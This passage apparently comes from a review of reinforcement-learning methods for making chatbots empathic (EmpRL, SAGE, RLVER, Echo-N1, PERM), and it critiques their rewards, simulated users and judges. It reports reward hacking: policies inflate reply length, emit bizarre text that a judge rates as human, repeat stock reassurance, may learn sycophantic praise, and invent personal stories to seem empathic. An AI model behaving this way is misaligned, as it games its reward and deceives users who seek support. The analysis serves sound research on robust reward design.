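Capping the reward at 1 makes this penalty stronger than it looks. By the formula for the best possible policy, with $r$ at most 1 and $\beta$ at 0.2, training can multiply the probability of a perfect reply, relative to a worthless one, by at most $e^5$, or about 148. The one-in-a-million garbled reply from the earlier example, which became dominant when the score could reach 6, would then appear at most about once in 6,700 replies. Real training only approaches this ideal policy, but the calculation suggests that a bounded reward protects against a classifier's mistakes as much as the penalty does.

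Ma and colleagues devised Emp-F1 to measure the result, using the same three classifiers. It compares the level of each generated reply with the level of the human reply and averages the agreement over the three components, on a scale from 0 to 100. Common levels count for more than rare ones. The table shows their results with parts of the method removed.

| | Emp-F1 | Perplexity | Diversity (distinct-2) |
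|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 65.7 | 11.95 | 25.2 |
| PPO with the KL penalty but no empathy reward | 65.9 | 12.10 | 25.1 |
| PPO with the empathy reward but no KL penalty | 68.9 | 14.49 | 29.9 |
| Full EmpRL | 69.4 | 12.90 | 29.0 |

Running PPO without the empathy reward changed almost nothing, so the reward caused the rise from 65.7 to 69.4. The uncertainty in the final figure was about 0.2 over five runs. EmpRL also improved on imitation in a second collection, drawn from two Reddit forums, where Emp-F1 rose from 69.8 to 72.7.

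Diversity went up, whereas in PARTNER it went down, possibly because the two systems have different aims. Human replies vary in how much warmth, understanding and curiosity they show, so a policy can't match them all with one stock phrase, but a policy that only has to raise the empathy level can repeat its highest-scoring phrase. The evidence for this explanation is thin, since the systems also differ in their data, models and tasks. High diversity isn't always good, since the run without the KL penalty was the most diverse and had the worst perplexity.

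Without the penalty, perplexity kept rising during training, so Ma and colleagues report the model after 600 steps instead of 1,600. By then it had already made 85 per cent of the full system's gain in Emp-F1. They conclude that the penalty is necessary, which seems right for fluency. But the table has no result for the full system after 600 steps, so we can't tell whether the penalty directly helped the model match empathy levels or just made longer training possible.

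The empathy training slightly reduced the model's overlap with human replies on a dataset of ordinary small talk. EmpRL scored 17.7 on BLEU-2, which measures this overlap, compared with 18.7 for the model trained only by imitation.

### Where the score and the raters part

Ma and colleagues also asked three people to rate replies to 100 conversations from 1 to 5 for empathy, without telling them which system had written which reply. The comparison included ChatGPT (the older gpt-3.5-turbo, with two example replies in its prompt), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that the researchers had trained to imitate the human replies, and three earlier systems built for empathetic dialogue.

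| System | Emp-F1 | Human rating for empathy |
|---|---|---|
| EmpRL | 69.4 | 3.73 |
| Llama 3, imitation | 67.7 | 3.20 |
| T5, imitation | 65.7 | no rating |
| ChatGPT | 64.8 | 4.19 |
| CASE | 64.7 | 2.27 |
| CEM | 63.3 | 2.22 |
| MoEL | 59.3 | 2.11 |

ChatGPT has a lower Emp-F1 than the plain T5 model, which had no empathy reward, yet the human raters found ChatGPT the most empathic of the six systems they judged. Its Emp-F1 is nearly the same as CASE's, but the raters scored ChatGPT almost two points higher on a five-point scale.

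Emp-F1 measures how closely a reply's level of empathy matches that of the human reply, so a model that is consistently more empathic than the human will get a low score. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the classifiers are bad at recognising empathy. In one of the published examples, somebody complains that a neighbour with an aggressive dog kept them from taking their own dogs out before work. The human reply suggests a petition to kick the neighbour out. ChatGPT's reply begins "That's frustrating" and suggests talking to her. Most readers would call ChatGPT's reply more empathic, and that difference from the human reply would count against it.

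Without ChatGPT, the two columns rank the remaining five systems in the same order. All five learned from replies in EmpatheticDialogues, while ChatGPT was given only two examples. Emp-F1 therefore seems to track human opinion reasonably well among models that imitate this collection with varying success. It fails once a model can write better replies than those in the collection, which is when a developer would most need a reliable score.

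The human evidence also has weaknesses. The three raters were graduate students from the team's research group, and their agreement on the 1-to-5 scale was low, with kappas between 0.24 and 0.31. Agreement was better (0.41 to 0.47) when they compared two replies directly. In those comparisons, EmpRL lost to ChatGPT more than four times as often as it won (44 per cent against 10 per cent, with 46 per cent tied), though Ma and colleagues add the ties to the wins and describe it as competitive. Any loyalty among the raters would presumably have favoured EmpRL, so ChatGPT's lead is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

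A bigger gap is that nobody rated the T5 model before reinforcement learning, so the ratings don't show how much of EmpRL's score of 3.73 came from the empathy reward. The only direct evidence on that is Emp-F1, which is measured with the same classifiers that supplied the reward. Raters did prefer EmpRL to a much larger Llama 3 model, by 42 per cent to 35 per cent with the rest tied, which is encouraging for such a small system.

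Matching also doesn't stop a policy from overdoing empathy. When someone said that the toy shop chain Toys-R-Us had closed, EmpRL answered, "Ouch! You must be really sorry," and asked where else they could take the kids. The speaker had mentioned neither regret nor children. EmpRL's reply fits warmth, interpretation and a question into three short sentences, whereas the human responder only remembered the closure and called it sad. Ma and colleagues present EmpRL's reply as a success because it covers both affective and cognitive empathy.

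### Classifier rewards since 2025

Newer systems tend to give an empathy classifier a smaller role or replace it with an emotion classifier. In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 with PPO on transcripts from *In Treatment*, a television series about a therapist. Their reward has five parts: text quality, emotional alignment, relevance to the context, empathetic content and the tone of the reply.

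Zhang and Ive argue on clinical grounds against rewarding as much empathy as possible. A person with post-traumatic stress disorder who is having a flashback needs a neutral reply that grounds them in the present, and telling them how terrifying it must be could make them more agitated. Zhang and Ive cite clinical literature for this but did not test it on patients. If they are right, our top-scoring reply to the person with the anxiety attack could be wrong for somebody in a superficially similar state, and neither a 6 on EPITOME nor the score of an average human reply would be a safe target.

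Their own solution is to reward the model for matching the emotion of the therapist in the transcript. After each reply, the model also outputs a label for that emotion. The trained model got the label right 99.3 per cent of the time, against 67.0 per cent for the original GPT-2. This result is less impressive than it seems because most of the therapist's labels are "neutral", and because the label is separate from the reply, so a policy could learn to predict it without writing any differently. The comparison also includes the effect of the supervised training that preceded the reinforcement learning.

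Adding terms to the reward helps against gaming only if they carry enough weight to offset what the model gains by exploiting the flaw in the main term. Zhang and Ive say that a reward with several parts solves the problem, but PARTNER's results give some reason to doubt this, since its extra terms for coherence and mutual information had almost no effect on the qualities they were supposed to protect.

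Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DELTA*, use matching in a different sense. Their target is the client's emotion, not a human reply. Separate classifiers estimate the client's mix of emotions from face, voice and words, and another estimate covers the emotions in the chatbot's reply. The reward, which GRPO then raises, is an average of three similarities:

$$r(y) = \frac{\sum_m w_m \left(1 - \text{JSDist}(p_y, p_u^{(m)})\right)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

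Here $p_y$ is the mix of emotions in the reply, $p_u^{(m)}$ is the client's mix estimated from source $m$, and $w_m$ is that source's weight. The Jensen–Shannon distance is 0 when two mixes are identical and largest when they have no emotion in common.

Yang and colleagues say they want emotions compatible with the client's "without rigid mirroring", but their formula rewards mirroring most. If a client's face, voice and words all showed only anger, an angry reply would earn the full reward and a calm one the lowest. Real estimates are less extreme, and the three sources often disagree, so in practice the highest-scoring reply blends several emotions. Rewarding mirroring is still questionable for a counsellor, who often has to stay calm when the client can't.

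With this method, Qwen3-8B's overall counselling quality rose from 73.3 to 75.9 out of 100, as scored by Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the higher-scoring system also used a team of models to describe the client's face and voice before the reply, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

The EPITOME classifier remains in use, although not always as a reward. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) retrained it on the 3,000 labelled pairs in the public Reddit data and used it to measure attempts to make a language model more empathic by steering its internal representations, without reinforcement learning. On emotional reactions, the retrained classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.738, essentially the same as the original despite six years of progress in language models.

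### Rewarding the next emotion instead

All of these rewards are based on the reply itself. An older idea is to reward a reply for its effect on the other person, which a developer can estimate by predicting their next message. In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to predict, from a message and a reply, whether the person's next message would be positive or negative. It was about 71 per cent accurate. They used its prediction as the reward to train a small dialogue model with REINFORCE, while continuing to train the model to imitate human replies.

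A comparison version was rewarded for the positivity of its own reply. When somebody described freezing as their turn came to board a roller coaster, it replied, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" The look-ahead version replied, "Oh wow! I bet you were scared." Crowdworkers rated replies to 50 conversations for empathy from 1 to 5. The model without reinforcement learning averaged 3.01, the version rewarded for its own positivity 3.18, the look-ahead version 3.33, and the human replies 3.65. About half of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from a cheerful tone, and the rest came from considering the other person's reaction.

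*CheerBots* (Jhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaced the prediction with a simulated speaker that writes an answer. The reward is the change in how positive the speaker's messages are from the start to the end of the conversation. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the part of the system that chooses which emotion the next reply should express. Before training, this part chose fairly evenly among the available emotions, but afterwards it mostly chose a few, including joyful, proud and caring.

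This is a clear example of a policy learning to produce replies that earn a high reward, and the result is not obviously bad. The trained chatbot suggested to somebody who felt unprepared for a job interview that "maybe it went better than you thought" and that they had gained some experience anyway. EPITOME would probably give that reply a low score, for the same reason it gives one to "Everything will be fine." University students rated the trained version 3.65 for empathy, the version without reinforcement learning 3.33, and the human replies 3.51. But they also saw the speaker's next message, so a grateful answer may have raised the rating of the reply before it.

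Training also made the chatbot, which chooses its replies from a collection, less likely to pick the reply a person had actually given. In a test with 100 candidates, it picked that reply 25 per cent of the time, down from 65 per cent. A reward for matching human replies would have penalised this change. Together with ChatGPT's results in the EmpRL comparison, the drop suggests that the replies in EmpatheticDialogues are good enough for teaching a weak model but too low a standard for judging a strong one.

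*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) applies the same idea to chatbots that carry out tasks. The policy generates several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each with an emotion scored +1, 0 or −1. PPO then uses each reply's score relative to the others. If the simulated user is equally content with every reply, the scores are identical and the policy learns nothing from that message, even if some replies show more understanding than others.

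## A simulated user's emotion as the reward

CheerBots rewarded replies for making a simulated speaker's messages more positive, regardless of what the speaker wanted from the conversation. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presented SAGE, a simulator from the Chinese technology company Tencent that includes the speaker's wishes in the score. SAGE doesn't require the simulator to have feelings, despite the paper's title. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V3, plays a person with a problem and rates that person's mood from 0 to 100 after each reply.

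Before the conversation starts, a language model invents the simulated user. The persona covers their age, job, habits and way of speaking. The background describes what happened to them, whom they are in conflict with and what they have already tried. The user also has an open goal, usually a heart-to-heart talk, and a hidden intention, such as getting advice or having somebody listen. The background also specifies which kinds of reply will raise or lower their mood.

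After each reply, the simulator considers a fixed series of questions about what the reply was trying to convey, whether it fits the person's goal and hidden intention, what the person thinks, and how they feel about the reply. It then changes the person's mood score by between −10 and +10 points. Next, it reasons again to write the person's next message, which may hint at the hidden intention but must not state it. The person says thank you and goodbye if the score reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it gets very low. The chatbot sees only the messages, not the person's thoughts or mood score.

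Suppose the person about to have an anxiety attack has a mood of 40 and a hidden wish for practical help. "Sit down and breathe out slowly" might add 8 points and "This must be terrifying" only 2. For someone who just wants a listener, the simulator could reverse those numbers. EPITOME gives the advice 0 in both cases. SAGE has an advantage here because its score can depend on the person as well as the words.

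### The evidence for the mood scores

Zhang and colleagues tested ten chatbot configurations on 100 scenarios and compared the simulated users' final moods with two other ratings. The moods correlated at 0.82 with ratings on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how a client experiences a helper, and at 0.79 with ratings of the conversations for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection.

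The ratings on this established psychological inventory came from DeepSeek-V3, not from clients. The model read the inner thoughts it had generated for the simulated person and rated how well they fitted 12 statements from a short version of the inventory. It also produced the second set of ratings, using criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn up. The correlations therefore mostly show that DeepSeek-V3 is consistent with itself. A simulator that is consistently wrong about what comforts people could score just as well on this test.

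The human evidence is better, though there is less of it. Four annotators, given the same information as the simulator, judged whether the simulated user's mood should rise or fall at 100 points in conversations. On average they agreed with the simulator 85.3 per cent of the time, more often than they agreed with one another (78.5 per cent). So the simulator, DeepSeek-V3, seems to change the user's mood much as a reader would expect.

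However, the annotators judged only the direction of the change in emotion, and training also depends on its size. They were also given the script describing what should please the character, so they were partly checking whether the simulator had followed its instructions. None of them had the character's problem, and *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* found that outsiders are often poor at telling what a writer feels.

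Zhang and colleagues also replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o and with two versions of Gemini 2.5. The chatbots' ranking barely changed, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. DeepSeek-V3's scores were also not simply biased towards its own writing, since it gave its own December 2024 version a score of 37.6, which put it 12th out of 18 models.

That leaderboard dates from spring 2025. GPT-4o's March 2025 version led with 79.9, while its August 2024 version scored 31.8 and Qwen2.5-72B came last with 19.1. By 9 June, a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken first place with 82.4. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is out of date.

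SAGE scores correlate at about 0.7 with scores on Arena, a leaderboard built on people's preferences between chatbots, across the 18 models in Zhang and colleagues' table (calculated from the published figures). A good part of a SAGE score may therefore reflect how capable a chatbot is in general. Zhang and colleagues argue that SAGE measures something unrelated to general helpfulness, because the two rankings differ. Some models do rank very differently, such as GPT-4.1, which is ninth on Arena and second on SAGE, but the table doesn't support a claim that strong.

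### Training on the final mood

RLVER, by many of the same people at Tencent, uses SAGE for training as well as testing. Wang and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. If $e_T$ is the mood when the conversation ends, the reward is

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

so a conversation that ends with a mood of 72 earns 0.72. In the GRPO runs, the policy held four conversations per scenario, and the update compared their final moods. A clumsy reply in the best conversation would become more likely along with the good ones around it, although over thousands of conversations such accidents should largely cancel out.

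The training set has 500 scenarios, divided fairly evenly among eight hidden intentions. The simulated people want:

- agreement that they are not at fault (66 scenarios);
- help to reflect on their own part and grow (66);
- a critical analysis of what went wrong (66);
- deep empathy instead of simple comfort (64);
- an attentive listener (63);
- an analysis of other people's motives (60);
- advice that really helps (58);
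- sincere praise for something they did (57).

The test, known as the Sentient Benchmark, uses another 100 scenarios with the same eight intentions. Wang and colleagues also built a chit-chat test, in which the simulated person wants everyday conversation instead of emotional support. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model with no special training in empathy, using PPO and GRPO. With each algorithm, they trained two versions of the model, one that writes out its thoughts before replying and one that replies directly.

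| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Mood reached 100 | Mood ended below 10 | Chit-chat | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 | 77.8 |
| PPO, direct | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 | 76.2 |
| PPO, with thoughts | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| GRPO, direct | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 | 77.4 |
| GRPO, with thoughts | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 | 75.2 |

The best model lost almost no general ability. It solved six fewer of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500. Its score rose slightly on a programming test (from 26.7 to 28.0) and fell slightly on following instructions (from 70.4 to 68.6).

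The trained model scored 79.2 on the benchmark, close to GPT-4o's 79.9, and Wang and colleagues present this as near-frontier performance from a much smaller model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o had never trained against this simulator and received a shorter prompt.

The chit-chat results better show how far the skill extends. The trained model matched GPT-4o on the kind of scenario it was trained on, but in chit-chat, which it was not trained on, it scored 62.1 against GPT-4o's 80.9. Its 24-point gain in chit-chat is still a good result, though the same kind of simulator produced these scores too.

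Training the model to write out its thoughts before replying helped with both algorithms. A language model judge rated the PPO version with thoughts highest for insight into the person's needs (3.44 out of 5) and for depth of empathy (3.56). It rated the PPO version that replied directly highest for practical solutions (3.77).

In the published example, a person whose boss cut them off in a meeting secretly wants praise and support. The version with thoughts tells them that they showed guts, while the direct version offers to help improve the proposal. When the person says they would rather be told that somebody believes in them, the direct version goes back to improving the proposal.

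Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the thinking step, but the two prompts differ in other ways. The prompt for direct replies also asks for brief, casual messages with interjections, whereas the other prompt asks the model to consider emotionally intelligent strategies. Those instructions could easily explain some of the gap. The difference between the algorithms looks even less certain. On the 30 test scenarios tracked during training, GRPO with thoughts scored 83.8 and PPO with thoughts scored 79.7, the reverse of the order in the table.

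### A harder simulator

Wang and colleagues built a more demanding simulated user, which never reveals its hidden intention and whose mood improves only when a reply addresses that intention. On the same set of replies, its mood rose after 33.1 per cent of them, compared with 52.4 per cent for the default version. They then trained two policies on it with PPO and tested all four PPO policies on both simulators.

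| Trained on | Form of reply | Score with default simulator | Score with harder simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | with thoughts | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Default simulator | direct | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Harder simulator | with thoughts | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Harder simulator | direct | 19.8 | 25.9 |

Models trained with the harder simulator did worse than those trained with the default one, even when tested on the harder simulator. The likely reason, which Wang and colleagues also suggest, is that a weak model rarely produced replies that pleased the simulated user. The untrained model already failed in 76 per cent of conversations with the default simulator, and if nearly every conversation fails, the rewards hardly differ and the model learns very little from them.

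The new simulator played a user who was both harder to please and more secretive, and either change could have caused the worse results, so this doesn't show that strict scoring is a bad idea in general. Training might also have gone better if the policy had started with the easier simulator and moved to the harder one after learning the basics.

### Whether a mood can be verifiable

RLVER stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards". The word "verifiable" matters because rewards that a program can check are reputed to be hard to game. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which an automatic checker replaces human labelling. RLVER's test of instruction following works this way. For example, one instruction is to write more than 400 words, which a program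 can count. Such checkers also make mistakes, but even then a right answer exists.

Wang and colleagues give several reasons for calling a simulated user's emotion score "verifiable". They describe the scores as deterministic because each one follows from set reasoning steps about the persona, the conversation and the goal. Each score also comes with a written explanation, whereas a reward model trained on people's preferences usually returns only a number. And because the simulated users want different things, one trick should not work on all of them.

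Their last argument concerns length, since a policy can often raise an automatic score by writing more. The PPO model with thoughts started out more concise than the one without, and its output grew longer only after its score had risen. The GRPO model with thoughts was more concise than the one without for most of training.

The length evidence is convincing, but it rules out only one shortcut. Determinism is a much weaker defence, because a score can be perfectly repeatable and wrong, as the EPITOME classifier's scores for the altered Ubuntu chats were. DeepSeek-V3's numbers are also probably not strictly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues had it rate the simulated thoughts, they averaged three runs, which would have been pointless if the ratings never varied.

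The background lists what should please the character, so a reader can check whether a rise of eight points fits the list, and SAGE's four annotators did something close to that. This makes the reward easier to inspect than a bare number from a reward model. But a language model wrote the list, and the training update uses only the number, so a bad explanation doesn't reduce the policy's reward. The reward is also still a language model's judgement, and there is no correct answer for the character's mood to check it against.

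This problem is worse because DeepSeek-V3 supplied the reward during training, simulated the people in the benchmark and classified the strategies in the policy's replies. If the policy had learned to exploit one of DeepSeek-V3's biases, its benchmark score would have risen as well. Zhang and colleagues found close agreement between simulators, but they measured it on chatbots that had not been trained against any of them, so the concern remains. A more useful test would be to have GPT-4o or Gemini simulate the people talking to the trained policy and measure how much of the gain remained.

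### What the policy learned to do

Wang and colleagues tracked which strategies the policy used during training. Praise and what they call deep empathy rose most clearly. For PPO with thoughts, the frequency of deep empathy went from 0.8 to 6.53. They describe these figures as proportions of turns, but a proportion can't exceed 1, so they are probably counts per conversation. Advice stayed rare. Early in training, each use of advice lowered the simulated user's mood by about 4 points, but by the end advice raised the mood, which suggests that the policy had learned when to offer it.

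More praise may be an improvement, since an untrained model that lectures people could use some, and 57 of the 500 scenarios call for it. But the frequencies are totals, with no breakdown by what the simulated person wanted. They therefore don't show whether the policy learned to recognise the people who hoped for praise and praised mostly them, or whether it praised everybody, including the 66 who wanted a critical analysis, because praise raises the score with DeepSeek-V3.

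There is some reason to suspect the second. Wang and colleagues write that the default simulator "may respond positively to general encouragement or support" even when a reply misses the person's goal. In some scenarios, the person wants to hear that they are not at fault. The reward there comes from agreeing with them, whether or not they are blameless, so training on these scenarios could teach sycophancy.

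On the other hand, the policy can't have learned only flattery. When tested on the harder simulator, which responds only when a reply addresses the goal, policies trained on the default simulator still scored higher than those trained on the harder one. Their scores were lower than on the default simulator, by 20 points for the version with thoughts and 14 for the direct version. General encouragement might have been earning some of those lost points, but the harder simulator also reveals less, which makes it more difficult for any chatbot.

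The direct models drifted towards stock reassurance, yet their scores still rose steeply, which is perhaps the clearest sign that the reward can be easy to earn. Stock phrases can't explain the whole rise, since these models also rated highly for practical solutions, but the reward evidently did little to discourage such phrases. Writing out thoughts did not eliminate them either. In the example about the meeting, the second reply from the version with thoughts includes "You are not alone".

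### The supporter's own story

The category of deep empathy covers four kinds of reply. The supporter can restate the problem with sympathy, pick up on an unspoken need, say that they would feel the same way, or tell a story from their own life. The last two are forms of self-disclosure, and no chatbot can honestly tell a story from its own life. The instructions for classifying replies illustrate this kind with a supporter who remembers crying under the quilt in their final year of high school.

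That story could be very comforting from a friend. But a language model has never been to high school, so the same story from a chatbot is a lie, and Wang and colleagues count it as deep empathy. Their figures combine the four kinds, so an unknown share of the rise to 6.53 may come from invented experience. EPITOME also doesn't account for whether a shared experience is invented.

The set-up also encourages the pretence. Both prompts tell the policy that it is chatting with a friend, and the simulator has no instruction to lower the mood when the policy invents a past for itself. In the published example, the direct model offers to "grab a bite later" and go over the proposal that evening.

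A developer could reduce the problem with fairly little effort by making the simulated person aware that they are talking to a machine and having them react badly to personal stories that couldn't be true of a machine. This would probably also make the scores more realistic, because a simulated person who mistakes the chatbot for a friend can't react to its being an AI, as participants did in the studies by Rubin and colleagues.

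### Conversations with difficult people

SAGE's simulated people may be sad or irritable, but they are honest about their situation and willing to be helped. In *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when they aren't. Their Adversarial Empathy Benchmark contains six types of conversation, based on psychological research, in which the simulated person does things like gaslighting the chatbot (trying to make it doubt what was said), escalating the conflict or demanding unconditional validation. The scoring penalises formulaic replies.

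The study compared two RLVER models with two untrained Qwen models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Each model replied both with and without written thoughts, which made eight conditions. The conditions used matching scenarios and had 60 conversations each, 480 in total.

The PPO model with thoughts averaged a final score of 0.963, against 0.761 for the untrained model of the same size, a large and statistically significant difference. None of its conversations collapsed, and it detected the person's hidden intention 47 per cent more often. So RLVER did not break, at least in this test. A policy that had learned only stock phrases would presumably have scored worse.

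The paper's second measure, the Emotional Consistency Score, separates how well a model tracks the person's emotional state from how well it improves that state. The trained model's tracking did not differ significantly from that of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model with thoughts (p = 0.650). Sixty conversations per condition could miss a small difference, but there is no sign of an improvement nearly as large as the one in the final score.

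Better detection of intentions without better tracking of emotions is consistent with how RLVER trains. The simulated user's mood goes up when a reply suits their hidden intention. Training therefore rewards the policy for working out what the user wants. It rewards acknowledging their feelings only when doing so pleases them. Working out what someone wants is a useful skill in a supporter, but it is narrower than the understanding that EPITOME's interpretation component is meant to capture.

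The tracking score used by S K and colleagues covers only what is observable in the replies, so they don't claim that the model lacks internal understanding. They also say that their findings hold within this family of simulators and are not evidence of readiness for clinical use.

The final scores also call for caution. An untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.761 with these difficult users, whereas Wang and colleagues measured only 13.3 out of 100 for their untrained Qwen model with cooperative ones. The two scales can't be equivalent, and if the maximum is 1, scores this close to it leave little room to tell good models apart. A high score is also hard to interpret when a user demands unconditional validation, because the chatbot may have earned it by giving in. A penalty for formulaic replies doesn't necessarily prevent this, since a chatbot can give in using original and very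 personal language.

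## Preference-trained reward models and language-model judges

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to give either one a mark out of 100. Developers train a reward model on such choices, using pairs of replies to the same message with the better one labelled. The labels can come from people or from another language model. The reward model can then score replies that nobody has labelled.

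The usual method, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people would choose one reply over the other. With $r$ for the score, $y^+$ for the better reply and $y^-$ for the worse:

$$P(y^+ \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y^+) - r(x,\,y^-))}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose people preferred "This must be terrifying" to "Everything will be fine". If the model scores them 1.5 and 0.5, it gives that choice a probability of 73 per cent, and widening the gap from 1 to 3 would raise this to 95 per cent. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73 per cent, so a single score means nothing on its own. The model also learns from any feature that separates the preferred replies from the rejected ones. If the preferred replies happen to be longer, it can predict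 many of the choices by scoring longer replies higher.

A scalar reward model returns only a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes its reasons and then gives a verdict, usually on which of two replies is better. Unlike the judges in earlier sections, which also produce text but rely on a prompt, it has extra training in judging replies.

### Echo-N1

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of the two kinds in empathy training. The researchers work for NatureSelect, a start-up developing an AI companion, and tested the method on a model for their own product, so they had a commercial interest in its success.

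Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training pairs in two stages. In the critique stage, it summarised the user's situation, preferences and sensitivities, then wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5. The annotator who had labelled the original conversation checked the results. In the rewriting stage, Gemini revised replies graded 3 or lower and eventually produced a "golden" version. Replies graded 4 or 5 stayed unchanged, because revision often made them worse. Each training pair consisted of a golden reply and a lower-scoring one.

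Zhang and colleagues used these pairs to train a 72-billion-parameter scalar model, WorldPM, and a generative judge based on Qwen3-32B. The judge was trained by reinforcement learning too, and it could earn a reward for a correct verdict by guessing or by relying on style. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the reward quickly levelled off and accuracy on new pairs fell. They then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the quality of the reasoning, and accuracy kept improving.

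In a published example, a student preparing for an entrance exam says they are breaking down from all the memorising. The judge gives 3 points to a reply that says "Having to memorize so much must be overwhelming" and asks whether the student is still memorising. It gives 5 points to a reply that says just hearing about it "gives me a headache", calls the memorising torture and offers to find some instrumental music.

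The verdict is defensible, but one of the reasons is wrong. The judge criticises the first reply for missing that the memorising itself causes the distress, although the reply says so. The judge also does not object to a chatbot claiming to have a headache.

The table shows how often each model picked the better reply. The familiar pairs came from the same annotators as the training data. Kimi K2, another language model, wrote the replies in the unfamiliar pairs.

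| Reward model | Familiar pairs | Unfamiliar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM, scalar | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Echo-N1 judge, 32 billion parameters | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Echo-N1 judge, 8 billion parameters | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 77.7% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The scalar model did better than the trained judge on both sets. The comparison slightly disadvantages the generative models, which had to give the right answer with the two replies in both orders, but a developer looking at these figures would have seen no reason to avoid the scalar model.

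### Training against the two reward models

To train the companion itself, Zhang and colleagues paired each message with a reference reply written by Gemini and graded 3, which in their scheme means well-intentioned but clearly flawed. The policy received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its reply to the reference and 0 otherwise. They dropped messages on which the policy already beat the reference reliably.

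A mid-quality reference makes sense because methods like GRPO learn from differences within a group. If two of eight replies beat the reference, the average reward is 0.25, and those two get an advantage of +1.73 while the other six get −0.58. If all eight win or all eight lose, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. With an excellent reference, a weak policy would produce many groups in which all eight replies lose.

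Training went wrong when WorldPM supplied the reward. Within a few steps, replies grew longer until they hit the maximum length, and the reward rose with them. This happened with both GRPO and its variant DAPO. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, at first rose with length and reward, then fell as the reward approached its maximum. This suggests that the policy explored at first, then settled on long replies because they received higher rewards.

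Zhang and colleagues attribute the fault to their own data, in which the better reply was usually the longer one, so WorldPM learned to reward length regardless of content. The familiar test pairs could hardly reveal this bias if their better replies were also longer.

Under the generative judge, entropy also rose and fell, but the reward grew steadily and the replies did not run to the maximum length. Further runs with WorldPM tested two other parts of the design:

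- Without a reference reply, the runaway growth in length began after about 3,000 samples. When the reward was instead the probability of beating a high-scoring reference, it began after about 4,000.
- Replacing that probability with a simple win or loss delayed the problem further.

Both changes helped, but neither corrected a reward model that strongly favoured longer replies. A win-or-lose reward limits how much the policy can gain from one reply, much as EmpRL's cap of 1 does, but it can't help if the longer reply always wins.

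This comparison doesn't establish that written reasoning makes a reward model robust, although Zhang and colleagues more or less conclude that it does. The stable run also included a second reward, for sounding human, which could have prevented the problem by itself because a reply that rambles to the maximum length doesn't sound much like a person chatting. The two reward models also started from different base models. A fair test would give both the same second reward, the same reference and the same win-or-lose rule.

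Their experience with the second reward is better evidence of whether written reasons protect against gaming, because those judges were also generative. At first they prompted leading language models to classify whether a reply came from a human. The reward kept rising while the policy's output became stranger. One reply attacks "secular morality", calls the user a hero and a light, and ends "you, you, you". Gemini labelled it human with a confidence of 95 out of 100, and its written explanation cited the broken-off ending as evidence of real emotion.

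They then trained their own judges of human-likeness. One scored each reply without the surrounding conversation and was right about 91 per cent of the time, both on ordinary examples and on a collection of strange outputs from the earlier runs. Training against it still went badly, because the policy learned to sound natural while ignoring logic. The version that was also given the conversation identified only 31 per cent of the strange outputs but worked in training. Accuracy on a fixed test again did not predict which reward would work when the policy was trying thousands of new replies.

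### What the companion gained

After training, Echo-N1 completed 14 of 30 difficult conversations with simulated users. Qwen3-32B, the model it started from, completed none, and Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial model, completed 4. In a separate comparison of single replies, a language model judged Echo-N1's reply better than Qwen3-32B's 80 per cent of the time.

These gains are large, but Gemini wrote the graded replies and the references, and also scored the 30 conversations. Part of the improvement may be a closer match to what Gemini scores highly. Human ratings of the trained companion would show how much, but Zhang and colleagues don't report any.

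Echo-N1 scored well on helping the simulated users think differently about their problems, but in most conversations it made no progress on emotional connection, even though it was trained to win comparisons of empathy. Zhang and colleagues call this a severe shortcoming. The result suggests that good individual replies are not enough to make a good conversation.

### PERM

Wang and colleagues built PERM's reward without training a reward model. GPT-4o-mini grades each reply several times under different instructions, based on Barrett-Lennard's cycle. Two of the grades take the supporter's perspective and one takes the seeker's:

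- **Resonation** covers how well the policy understands the person. It applies to an analysis that the policy writes before its reply.
- **Expression** covers how well the reply conveys that understanding.
- **Reception** covers how the person would probably feel on getting the reply.

Each grade runs from 1 to 5 and is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward combines them with a harmonic mean:

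$$r_{\text{emp}} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}$$

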